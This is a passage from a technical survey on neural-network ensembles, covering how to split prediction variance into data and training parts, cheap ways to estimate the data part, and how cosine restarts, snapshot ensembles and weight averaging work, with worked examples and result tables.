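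Dwaracherla and colleagues make a stronger case for resampling. They object that Nixon and colleagues tested only small ensembles on tasks with little label noise, and scored each prediction separately. Their own tests also scored joint predictions, the probabilities an ensemble gives to combinations of outcomes, which depend on whether the members' errors at different inputs are correlated. On ordinary CIFAR-10, resampling gave no advantage. They then changed a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes, making those classes much noisier than the rest. With these labels, ten-member ensembles whose members each trained on a random 75% or 90% of the images made clearly better joint predictions, and the 90% version also made better individual ones. This makes sense because data-sampling variance should be larger where the labels are noisier, and training every member on identical data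 doesn't directly capture that variance.

But when each member has one data sample and one seed, the variance across members estimates only the sum D + P. A variance of 5 could mean that D is 1 and P is 4, or the reverse. Giving every member the same seed doesn't separate them, because it removes the seed effect but leaves the interaction between seed and data. Separating D from P requires training with at least two seeds on some of the samples, which turns the ensemble into a grid.

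Even the sum can be too small, as it was for the resampled ensembles on the artificial curve and the taxi trips.

### Members that share a pretrained model

Many networks now start from a model already trained on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning then continues training on examples for a particular task. If every ensemble member starts from the same pretrained model, a new seed affects only fine-tuning, where it typically changes the order of the task's examples and the initial weights of any new layer.

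Let O₁ be the random choices made in pretraining and O₂ those made in fine-tuning. For one set of fine-tuning examples S, the law of total variance splits the training variance again:

Var(h | S) = Var_O₁(E[h | S, O₁]) + E_O₁[Var_O₂(h | S, O₁)]

The members share O₁, so their disagreement can estimate only the second term, and only for that one pretrained model. The disagreement also leaves out the effect of the pretraining data. This affects two of Jain and Bates's four tasks, the news articles and the skin lesions, where the seeds term covers only the final stage. The data shares of 25% and 38% might have been lower if pretraining had used a new seed for each run.

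Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement the shared stage removes. They trained character-level language models part of the way, then made copies that continued on the same remaining text in different orders. They compared the visible loss of these copies with that of fully independent runs. The fraction of disagreement lost was approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the members share. This gives:

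| Shared part of training | Disagreement that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% |
| 12.5% | 66% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 62.5% | 30% |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 18% |

The first few per cent of training matter most. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that small changes send networks to different low-loss regions mainly when they occur early in training. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) likewise warns that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to settle in the same region.

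Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces disagreement further. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small added matrices, called adapters. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added adapters to models 62.5% of the way through training, pairs disagreed two to four times less than pairs in which all the weights could change. By the fitted formula, that is about 8–15% of the disagreement between independent runs.

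Ensemble members can have very different weights and still make similar predictions. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) describes 15 adapters trained from different seeds on one model to predict brain activity. The changes that any two adapters made to the weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the changes in their predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Adding seeds stopped helping after about 12 members, but adding a member built on a different pretrained model still improved accuracy.

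An ensemble on a shared model can still give useful error bars. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) covers networks that predict energies and forces and share everything except the last layer. It starts from one pretrained model and fine-tunes the ensemble with a loss that rewards well-calibrated uncertainty, aiming to match training from scratch with less computation. This loss fits the members' spread to their errors on the training examples. The spread can then be about the right size without measuring how much the prediction would change if someone repeated the pretraining.

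## Can the data part be estimated with only a few trainings?

A full grid of K training sets and J seeds takes K × J trainings. For CIFAR-10, Jain and Bates trained 650 networks, including the ensemble on the original data. At half an hour each, training them one after another would take almost two weeks.

Most of this computation goes to estimating the data part, D, because an ordinary deep ensemble is enough to estimate the training part, P. Estimating D requires training with extra seeds on every dataset to average out the training randomness. Researchers have tried to avoid the extra seeds by repeating only the end of training, by subtracting the training randomness, and by calculating the effect of new data without retraining.

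### Repeating only the end of training

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes introduce a method called Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*. They assume that the prediction of ensemble member i is

f_i(x) = f(x) + e_classical + e_optim,i

where f is the true function. The "classical" error comes from the data, so it is the same for every member. The "optimization" error comes from training and differs between members. Both errors are normal with mean zero, they are independent of each other, and their variances are D and P. The average of M members then has variance D + P/M.

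The method has three steps:

1. Train M networks as a deep ensemble, each predicting a mean and a noise variance. Save a copy of each network when a fraction r of its epochs remains.
2. For each network, simulate a new outcome for every training input, using a normal distribution with that network's predicted mean and variance.
3. Go back to the saved copy and repeat the remaining epochs on the simulated outcomes. Call the retrained network's prediction g_i(x).

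The two parts are then

P = Σ (f_i − f̄)²/(M − 1)

D = Σ (g_i − f_i)²/M

where f̄ is the ensemble's average prediction. If a network trained from scratch on the simulated outcomes, it would probably end in a different low-loss region, and the difference g_i − f_i would include training variance. A network that restarts late is likely to stay in the same region, so the difference should come mainly from the new outcomes. With five members and r = 0.3, the whole procedure costs as much as 6.5 trainings.

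Suppose five members predict 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and after retraining they predict 11, 10, 13, 13 and 15. Then P = 2.5 and D = 4/5 = 0.8, so the average prediction has a variance of 0.8 + 2.5/5 = 1.3. The confidence interval is f̄ ± t · √(D + P/M), where t comes from a t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. For an 80% interval, t is 1.53, which gives 12 ± 1.7.

Sluijterman and colleagues checked the split on simulated data, where the true function is known. They fitted random forests to real datasets, treated the forests as the truth, and simulated outcomes from them. They then applied the method to 50 networks trained on one simulated dataset, and measured the total variance with 50 more networks, each trained on newly simulated outcomes. The last column below is the total variance minus the training part, which the estimate of D should match.

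| Simulated data | Total variance | Training part | Data part, estimated | Data part, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 2.44 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 13.03 | 6.45 | 6.02 | 6.58 |
| Building energy use | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Robot arm | 0.0027 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |

The estimate of D is within 10% on the first three datasets but 60% too high on the robot arm. An interaction between seed and data could explain this. The error model assumes no interaction, but because each network keeps its seed when retrained, any interaction would be counted in both P and the estimate of D. The two parts would then sum to more than the total, as they do for the robot arm (0.0033 against 0.0027). Sampling error in the variances could also contribute.

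The estimate of D also depends on r, the fraction of the training that is repeated. On the Boston data, the average width of the 80% intervals rose from 2.84 with r = 0.1 to 3.4 with r = 0.3 and 3.7 with r = 0.4. If the training part was the same each time, the estimate of D roughly doubled between r = 0.1 and r = 0.4. It did not level off, so it is hard to know which value of r gives the right answer. Sluijterman and colleagues found that values between 0.2 and 0.4 worked well across their datasets.

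They tested the intervals on eight simulated datasets, generating outcomes 100 times for each and counting how often the 80% interval at each test input contained the true value. The new intervals had coverage closer to 80% than a plain ensemble's on seven of the eight. On the concrete data, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the actual coverage and 80% was 16 percentage points, compared with 29 for the plain ensemble and 57 for an ordinary bootstrap. The comparison favoured the plain ensemble because its interval used the full spread between members, although the variance of their average contains only a fifth of the training part.

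Even so, the typical gap for the new intervals ranged from 9 to 33 points across the eight datasets. Bias seems to be the main cause. The networks were consistently wrong at some test inputs, and an interval based only on variance does not allow for that. *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024) describes intervals that account for bias and reports better coverage than several bootstrap methods. But its experiments used 1,500 bootstrap samples, so they don't show that the approach works with a few trainings.

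Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles have some other limitations:

- The training inputs never change, so D leaves out the variance from drawing different inputs.
- The simulated outcomes are only as good as the networks' noise estimates. If a network mistakes its own bias for label noise, it simulates outcomes that are too noisy, which makes D too large.
- With five members, D rests on five differences. For a single test input, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.4 to 6 times the estimate, even if all the assumptions hold.
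- The tests covered only small regression problems, using networks with hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 units. The method needs a separate mean and variance from each network, which an ordinary classifier does not provide.

### Subtracting the training randomness

Huang and colleagues remove the training randomness with a second network, in what they call the procedural-noise-correcting predictor:

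1. Draw random initial weights and train a network on the real data.
2. Replace every outcome in the training set with zero, and train a second network from the same initial weights.
3. Subtract the second network's prediction from the first's.

(More precisely, the artificial outcomes are the average output of untrained networks, which is close to zero with the usual random weights.)

The method relies on very wide networks behaving almost linearly in their weights. A wide network's output is the sum of a great many small contributions, so each weight has to move only slightly for the network to fit the data. Over such small movements, the output changes almost in proportion to the weights. The network therefore acts like a linear model added to its random starting function, f₀. As explained earlier, its final prediction is

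f₀(x) + w(x) · (y − f₀(X))

where X and y are the training inputs and outcomes. The second network has the same f₀ and the same w(x), but its outcomes are zero, so it predicts f₀(x) − w(x) · f₀(X). Subtracting this from the first prediction leaves w(x) · y, which doesn't depend on the seed.

For example, suppose there is one training example with an outcome of 2, and w(x) = 0.5. Two seeds with quite different starting functions give the same corrected prediction:

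| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting function at the test input | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Starting function at the training input | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prediction after training on 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Prediction after training on 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Corrected prediction | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A network trained on zeros outputs values close to zero at the training inputs, but its output elsewhere still reflects the starting function, because training stops at the nearest set of weights that fits the examples. The output that remains at a test input is the training randomness there, so subtracting it leaves a prediction whose variance across datasets is D.

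Huang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data in which the outcome is the sum of the sines of the inputs, plus a little noise. With two inputs and 1,024 training examples, the average errors over ten repetitions were:

| Predictor | Networks trained | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 6.98 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two-member ensemble | 2 | 5.75 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Five-member ensemble | 5 | 1.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
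| Corrected predictor | 2 | 0.892 × 10⁻⁵ |

The corrected predictor had about half the error of the five-member ensemble and took two trainings instead of five. Averaging M networks divides only the training part by M, so extrapolating from the errors for one and five networks gives an error of about 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ for an infinite ensemble. The correction therefore removed most of the training variance, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

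However, the theory assumes an infinitely wide network trained to convergence using the whole dataset at every step, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values. It covers only the randomness from initial weights, not from data order or dropout. In the experiments, each hidden layer had 32 units per training example, or 32,768 units for 1,024 examples. At that ratio, CIFAR-10 would need 1.6 million units per layer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work can be seen as measuring uncertainty for linearized networks, and they leave classification to future work.

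### Batching and the cheap bootstrap

The correction replaces the J seeds in each row of a grid with two trainings, but estimating D still takes several datasets. Huang and colleagues give two ways to get them. The first, *batching*, suits large datasets:

1. Split the data into m equal parts.
2. Calculate a corrected prediction from each part, using two trainings per part.
3. Find the average A of these predictions and their variance S², dividing by m − 1.

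The confidence interval is A ± t · S/√m, where t has m − 1 degrees of freedom. If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, S²/m estimates D for the full dataset.

The second, the *cheap bootstrap*, also suits small datasets:

1. Calculate a corrected prediction C from the full dataset.
2. Draw R bootstrap samples and calculate a corrected prediction C_j from each.
3. Compute S² = Σ (C_j − C)²/R.

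Here the interval is C ± t · S, where t has R degrees of freedom, and S² estimates D directly. An ordinary bootstrap needs many samples because it estimates the distribution of the predictions. The cheap bootstrap can work with a single sample because, with enough data, C_j − C and the error in C are approximately independent and normal with the same variance, so their ratio follows a known distribution.

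Both methods can therefore work with just four networks, trained either on two parts of the data or on the full data and one bootstrap sample. But the intervals are then extremely wide. The table shows how their average width depends on the number of networks, compared with the width when D is known exactly. The widths are calculated assuming normal distributions and a perfect correction.

| Networks trained | Parts (batching) | Samples (cheap bootstrap) | Average width of 95% interval | True D, as a multiple of the estimate |
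|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5.2 times | 0.20 to 1,000 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 times | 0.27 to 39 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 1.3 times | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 22 | 11 | 10 | 1.1 times | 0.49 to 3.1 |

The interval for the prediction becomes reasonably narrow with about ten networks, but the last column shows that D remains very uncertain. These methods are much better at putting a reliable error bar on a prediction than at measuring the data's share of the variance.

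The sine experiment used four parts for batching and four bootstrap samples for the cheap bootstrap. It covered 16 combinations of dataset size and number of inputs, with 100 repetitions of each and always the same test input. Across these combinations, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95–99% of repetitions for batching and 97–100% for the cheap bootstrap. The cheap bootstrap averaged almost 99%, so its intervals were wider than necessary and it probably overestimated D. This could happen if some training randomness remained in both C_j and C, because the squared difference would include both contributions.

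The methods also did well on the Boston, concrete and energy data, where datasets differed only in the noise that Huang and colleagues added to the outcomes. For each of the three, they checked five test inputs 40 times each. The 95% batching intervals contained the assumed true value every time for 13 of the 15 inputs, which again suggests that the intervals were too wide. The cheap bootstrap's coverage ranged from 92.5% to 100%.

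Batching can also work without the correction. In their 2021 draft, Huang and colleagues trained one ordinary network on each of m parts of the data, so that S²/m estimates D + P/m. They then estimated P from a deep ensemble trained on the full data and subtracted P/m to get D. With five parts and a five-member ensemble, this takes ten trainings, half of them on a fifth of the data, and it doesn't need the wide networks that the correction requires. But it assumes P is the same for a fifth of the data as for all of it, and Jiménez and colleagues found that P fell as the training set grew. Huang and colleagues later called some of the draft's assumptions too restrictive, including that the data and training errors are uncorrelated.

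Estimating D from batching also depends on how fast the variance falls with more data. In their simulation of protein data, Sluijterman and colleagues found that the variance due to noisy outcomes fell more slowly than 1/n, closer to 1/√n. If D followed that rule, the variance for a quarter of the data would be twice that for the full dataset, instead of four times as under 1/n. Batching with four parts would then give half the correct value of D.

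### Estimating the effect of new data without retraining

*Influence functions* need only one trained network. They approximate how its weights would change if some training examples counted for more and others for less. If example i has weight w_i instead of 1, the new network weights are approximately

θ − H⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ (w_i − 1) ∇ℓ_i

where θ is the trained weights, ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradients give the direction in which the reweighted examples push the network, and H measures how strongly the loss resists. Drawing many sets of bootstrap weights and applying the formula to each gives many approximate networks, and the variance of their predictions estimates D.

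The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that reweighting moves this minimum only slightly, so it can't represent a jump to another low-loss region. It also holds the seed fixed, so it omits the seed's own effect but may include some of the interaction between seed and data.

For very wide networks, the 2021 draft by Huang and colleagues avoids the first difficulty by calculating the influence from the equivalent linear model, which has a single minimum. In simulations with 200 training examples, the estimates of D were 2–14% too high. With 1,000 examples they were up to 50% too high, but D was so small there that rounding in the reported values affects the comparison. The calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training example, which would have 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10.

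To try influence functions on a classifier, Jain and Bates trained one small convolutional network on 6,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. They calculated influences for the last two layers only, then drew 100 sets of bootstrap weights and computed the entropy gap between the resulting approximate networks. For comparison, they used a network with dropout left on during prediction, a common way to approximate Bayesian uncertainty. The two measures were correlated, but the influence-function estimates were about a tenth as large.

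Jain and Bates suggest that the estimates are small because a single trained network doesn't capture training randomness. That omission is an advantage for anyone who wants D alone, and the data part was also much smaller than the training part in their CIFAR-10 networks. But the experiment doesn't show that the estimates of D are correct. Freezing the earlier layers removes any effect that new data would have had on those layers. Dropout is also a poor benchmark for the size of the estimates, because Huang and colleagues found that the width of its intervals depended heavily on the dropout rate, which the user chooses.

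In a second test, Jain and Bates used *datamodels*, which are linear formulas that predict a network's output on one test image from the weights of all the training images. They applied 100 sets of random weights to existing datamodels for CIFAR-10. The resulting uncertainties ranked the test images in a similar order to dropout's, but were again consistently smaller. This may be partly because these datamodels predict only the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one, which reduces ten classes to two. Datamodels save little computation unless someone has already built them, because fitting them requires training many networks on different subsets of the data.

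Neither test compared the approximation with networks of the same design retrained on reweighted data. For a deep classifier, it is therefore safer to check any of these shortcuts against a small grid before relying on its estimate of D.

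## How do cosine restarts produce a snapshot ensemble?

A deep ensemble of six networks requires six full training runs, while a snapshot ensemble gets six networks from one run. In each of six cycles, the learning rate falls until the weights settle, and the program saves a copy of them. The learning rate then jumps back up so that the weights move away from where they settled.

### What the learning rate does

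The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves a weight for a given slope of the loss. Each step uses the slope from one mini-batch, which is a noisy estimate of the slope over the whole training set. This noise adds a random push to every step, and the size of the push is proportional to η.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. Each mini-batch gives the true slope, w, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After many steps at learning rate η, the weight wanders around 0 with a variance of η/(2 − η). With η = 0.2, a weight that starts at 10 gets to about 1 in ten steps, but it keeps wandering with a standard deviation of 0.33. With η = 0.002, it has only reached 9.8 after ten steps, but its standard deviation eventually settles at about 0.03. It therefore makes sense to start with a high learning rate and finish with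 a low one.

A high learning rate also keeps the weights out of narrow valleys. If the loss is ½hw², a larger h means a steeper, narrower valley. Ignoring noise, each step at learning rate η multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. When ηh is above 2, the distance grows and the weight leaves the valley. This rules out valleys with h above 10 at a rate of 0.2, but only those with h above 1,000 at a rate of 0.002.

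*Snapshot Ensembles* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how training schedules traditionally kept the learning rate high until progress stopped, then dropped it once or twice so that the weights could settle into a nearby minimum.

### Warm restarts

Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, proposed raising the rate again after it has fallen. Within each cycle, it follows half a cosine wave:

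η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π · T_cur/T_i))

Here T_i is the length of cycle i in epochs, and T_cur is the number of epochs since the cycle began. T_cur can be fractional because the learning rate changes with every mini-batch. The cosine falls from 1 to −1 over the cycle, so the learning rate falls from η_max to η_min. T_cur then returns to zero and the rate jumps back to η_max. The restart is "warm" because training continues from the current weights instead of reinitializing them.

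Later cycles can be longer. If the first lasts 10 epochs and each one after it is twice as long as the one before, the cycles last 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs, and the restarts come after epochs 10, 30, 70 and 150.

Loshchilov and Hutter wanted a good network early in training, without having to decide in advance how long to train. A restart makes predictions temporarily worse, so anyone who stops in the middle of a cycle uses the weights from the end of the last complete one. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the doubling cycles reached errors of about 4% and 20% two to four times sooner than the usual schedule. The table gives the error after a budget of 200 epochs, as the median of five runs with a 28-layer network:

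| Schedule | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Three sudden drops, starting from 0.05 | 4.13% | 20.21% |
| One cosine over 200 epochs | 3.86% | 19.98% |
| Restart every 50 epochs | 4.17% | 19.99% |
| First cycle of 10 epochs, then doubling | 4.03% | 19.58% |

The restarts affected training speed more than final accuracy. A single cosine decay without restarts did best on CIFAR-10, while cycles that doubled in length did best on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result used the weights from epoch 150 because the next cycle would have ended at epoch 310. Some of the speed came from lowering the learning rate early. A network twice as wide got below 19% error on CIFAR-100 after one 50-epoch cosine cycle, before any restart.

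Loshchilov and Hutter later extended restarts to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Their first attempt did not perform as well as ordinary gradient descent with restarts. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), they trace the problem to how Adam applied its penalty on large weights, and correct it.

### The snapshot algorithm

Huang, Li and colleagues saw that the end of each cycle provides a usable network, which would otherwise go to waste. Their method has five steps:

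1. Choose the total number of training steps T, the number of cycles M and the peak learning rate α₀.
2. Train for T/M steps while the rate falls along half a cosine from α₀ to almost zero.
3. Save a copy of the weights.
4. Return the rate to α₀ and continue from the current weights, until there are M copies.
5. To make a prediction, run the last m saved networks on the input and average their class probabilities.

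The learning rate at step t is

α(t) = (α₀/2) · (cos(π · mod(t − 1, ⌈T/M⌉)/⌈T/M⌉) + 1)

where ⌈T/M⌉ is the cycle length, rounded up to a whole number, and the mod term counts the steps already completed in the current cycle. This is Loshchilov and Hutter's formula with equal cycles and a minimum of zero.

One of the main experiments used 300 epochs, six cycles and a peak rate of 0.2. Each cycle lasts 50 epochs, and the rate in every cycle is the same:

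| Epochs since the cycle began | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 12.5 | 0.171 |
| 25 | 0.1 |
| 37.5 | 0.029 |
| 45 | 0.005 |
| 50 | Almost 0 |

The learning rate stays above half its peak for the first 25 epochs of each cycle, which gives the weights time to move, and is below a tenth of the peak for only the last ten. With mini-batches of 64 images, a cycle on CIFAR has about 39,000 steps, and the last step's rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the weights have effectively stopped moving. The program saves a copy of the network at epochs 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300. With m = 3, the ensemble averages the predictions of the networks from epochs 200, 250 and 300, which usually have the lowest errors.

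Training a snapshot ensemble takes as long as one ordinary run, but predicting with m snapshots takes m times as much computation as predicting with a single network. In about half of Huang, Li and colleagues' experiments, the last snapshot alone was no better than a network trained for the same time on a standard schedule, so the improvement in those cases came from averaging.

### How many cycles, and how high a peak?

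Huang, Li and colleagues tested these choices on the image classifiers of 2017. The "no cycles" column below shows ensembles of networks saved at equal intervals during standard training, in which the rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 halfway through and to 0.001 after three quarters. All figures are error rates on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Single network | No cycles | Cycles, peak 0.1 | Cycles, peak 0.2 |
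|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | 28.02% | 26.97% | 25.55% | 24.19% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 23.55% | 22.81% | 21.26% | 21.56% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 24.42% | 24.63% | 23.34% | 21.93% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 19.25% | 19.30% | 18.12% | 17.41% |

A peak learning rate of 0.2 gave a lower error than 0.1 in three of these four cases, and in 10 of 14 across all the datasets in that comparison. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that the larger jump in learning rate at each restart makes the snapshots differ more.

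Snapshots taken without cycles helped much less, and made both DenseNets slightly worse. This test is slightly unfair to them, because three of the six DenseNet snapshots were taken before the first drop in the learning rate, when errors were still high. Loshchilov and Hutter ran a fairer test in a revised version of their paper. Averaging networks from epochs 148, 149 and 150, at the end of a cycle, was no better than using epoch 150 alone. Averaging networks from epochs 30, 70 and 150, each at the end of a cycle, cut the error from 4.03% to 3.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.57% to 17.75% on CIFAR-100.

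With a fixed budget, more cycles mean shorter ones. Huang, Li and colleagues trained the 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs, with a peak of 0.2:

| Cycles | Epochs per cycle | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 22.92% |
| 4 | 75 | 22.07% |
| 6 | 50 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 37.5 | 21.89% |
| 10 | 30 | 22.16% |

Huang and colleagues (2017) recommend four to eight cycles. Two cycles are clearly too few, but the differences between four and ten cycles are probably too small to interpret. They span only 0.27 points of error, and when Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) repeated snapshot ensembling on CIFAR-100 with other networks in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, the error varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs. Most of the benefit came from the first few networks, and error fell most when the second and third joined the average.

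Larger datasets seem to need longer cycles. On ImageNet, Huang, Li and colleagues trained a 50-layer network for 90 epochs. A single network had an error of 24.01%, an ensemble from two 45-epoch cycles had 23.33%, and an ensemble from three 30-epoch cycles had 23.96%. The gain from three cycles was only 25 of the 50,000 validation images. They argue that 30 epochs are too few for the weights to settle when the dataset is this large.

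Delaying the cycles is another way to avoid poorly trained early snapshots. *SnapE* (Shaban and Paulheim, 2024) uses snapshot ensembles to predict missing links in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Some of its schedules hold the learning rate constant at first, so that the model can learn the main structure of the graph before the first cycle. This leaves time for fewer snapshots, but each should be a better model.

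### Do the snapshots reach separate minima?

In the one-weight example, every cycle would end at almost the same place, so averaging the snapshots would achieve nothing. The method needs a loss with many local minima. Huang, Li and colleagues describe training as converging to one local minimum, escaping it when the learning rate rises, and converging to another.

"Snapshot Ensembles: Train 1, Get M for Free" tests whether the snapshots lie in different minima by mixing the final weights of a 40-layer DenseNet with those of each earlier snapshot in varying proportions. If two sets of weights lie in the same minimum, their mixtures should also have low test error. For most of the cyclic snapshots, the error rose between the two sets of weights. Without cycles, the snapshots saved after the learning rate dropped appeared to lie in the same minimum as the final network.

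Two snapshots may lie in the same connected region of low loss even if the loss rises along the straight line between them. Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different seeds and found the same kind of rise. In one case on CIFAR-10, the test error reached 90% halfway along the line, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. But they also found a path with a single bend between the networks along which the loss stayed nearly constant.

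Loshchilov and Hutter's original case for restarts did not depend on escaping minima, and they write that they do not claim to have observed this effect. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) repeats this point before testing the idea. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018) describes a similar test, which looks for low-loss paths between the networks at epochs 30, 70 and 150 of one run. According to *BrachistoneLR* (2026), a comparison of schedules, that paper found that several standard justifications for restarts and related techniques did not hold up. Snapshots can still be useful without a complete explanation, because averaging only requires networks that are accurate and make different mistakes.

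### Shorter cycles and averaged weights

If low-loss regions are connected, the weights may not have to move far to produce a useful new network. Garipov and colleagues tested this by pairing a network at one end of a low-loss path with one partway along it. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along the path, the pair did as well as a pair made up of the networks at the two ends.

*Fast geometric ensembling* makes small changes to the weights late in training. It trains a network normally for about 80% of the training budget. The learning rate then falls and rises linearly in cycles of two to four epochs, and the method saves the weights each time the rate reaches its minimum. In a 164-layer network, the distance between successive sets of saved weights was about 7, compared with about 40 for ordinary snapshots.

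| Network | Snapshot ensemble: error | Networks | Fast geometric ensemble: error | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 16 layers | 26.4% | 5 | 25.7% | 22 |
| ResNet, 164 layers | 20.9% | 4 | 20.2% | 6 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 17.9% | 5 | 17.7% | 12 |

These are errors on CIFAR-100 for one ordinary training budget. Fast geometric ensembling had lower error each time, but it averaged more networks, so its predictions took more computation. On ImageNet, Garipov and colleagues started from a fully trained network with an error of 23.87%. Five more epochs of training produced an ensemble of four networks with an error of 23.31%, almost the same as Huang, Li and colleagues' best result.

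*Stochastic weight averaging* removes the extra cost of prediction. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, continued training with a constant or cyclic rate and averaged the saved weights themselves, instead of the predictions. When the n-th average is w̄ and the next saved weights are w, the new average is

(n · w̄ + w)/(n + 1)

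The result is a single network. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer using averages collected during training. Recalculating these averages takes one extra pass through the data.

The one-weight example shows why averaging weights can work. At a learning rate of 0.2, any single saved weight is typically 0.33 from the minimum, while the average of ten saved far enough apart to be independent is typically 0.11 away. Izmailov and colleagues similarly explain that training moves around the edge of a region of good weights, and averaging reaches its centre. Ten epochs of averaging improved accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea to work by Polyak and Ruppert around 1990, and notes that averaging may substitute for lowering the learning rate.

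Weight averaging requires networks from the same low-loss region. If a loss barrier separates two snapshots, averaging their weights would give a network at or near the top of that barrier. Weight averaging also produces only one prediction for each input, so there is no disagreement to measure.

### Restarts in 2025 and 2026

Most large training runs now lower the learning rate only once. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the most common schedule as a short warm-up from near zero followed by one cosine or straight-line decay. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) notes that the cosine schedule originally included several restarts, but that language models did best in 2022 experiments when one half-cosine lasted exactly as long as the training run. The term "cosine schedule" has therefore come to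 mean a schedule without restarts. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), for example, credits Loshchilov and Hutter for its "cosine schedule" but defines it as a warm-up and a single decay.

A newer alternative holds the learning rate constant after the warm-up and lowers it only at the end. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains that the decay can begin at any point in the constant phase. Nobody therefore has to fix the length of training in advance, which is the need that restarts originally served.

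Restarts remain a standard option for smaller experiments. *Revisiting Learning Rate Control* (2025) lists cosine annealing with warm restarts among the popular schedules, and the widely used programming library PyTorch includes it. Two of the 25 schedules in *Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures* (2026) use cosine annealing with warm restarts, with first cycles of two and five epochs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports about the same final training loss with and without restarts when fine-tuning a language model with 32 billion weights on cosine schedules.

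The term "snapshot ensemble" no longer always implies restarts. *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (2026) uses it for networks saved at chosen epochs of a single run, and combines their solutions or selects from them.

Cyclic schedules have also returned in language-model training, for cases where text is scarce and the model reads it many times. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained a model with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens. Their main experiment used two runs with 64 cycles each, which produced 128 snapshots. In each two-epoch cycle, the rate fell in a straight line to 8% of its peak while the weight decay rose. With a budget of only four epochs, cycles helped very little. It was better to train normally for three epochs and save four snapshots during the last one:

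| Use of the four epochs | Networks averaged | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 3.365 |
| Two cycles of two epochs | 2 | 3.360 |
| Three ordinary epochs, then four snapshots in the last | 4 | 3.326 |

With eight epochs of training, snapshots from four two-epoch cycles did as well as snapshots saved at the end. For larger budgets, the full method restarts the learning rate in cycles, trains each new snapshot to match the previous one's predictions, and uses a small set of held-out text to set each snapshot's weight in the average. Without training snapshots to match their predecessors, the loss after 256 epochs was 3.028 instead of 3.003.

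*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler recipe. After a warm-up, the learning rate stays constant until halfway through training and then follows one-epoch cycles, so a 16-epoch run gives eight snapshots. Cycling consistently beat holding the rate at its peak and allowed a learning rate about twice as high, while exactly when the cycles started made little difference. The comparison with a constant rate does not show that cycles beat one long decay. In early experiments, Baron and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from having snapshots imitate their predecessors, although the two papers share several authors and much of their training setup.

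## What is lost and saved by using snapshots instead of independent networks?

Snapshots save computation only during training. Six snapshots need as much storage, and as much computation to run, as six independent networks. Snapshots also usually make more similar mistakes than independent networks do, so averaging their predictions helps less.

### Training, waiting and prediction

The table compares four ways of using a network that normally trains for 300 epochs. The waiting time assumes one machine for each run.

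| | Training, in epochs | Waiting time, in epochs | Networks to store and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Six snapshots from one run | 300 | 300 | 6 |
| Six independent networks, full length | 1,800 | 300 | 6 |
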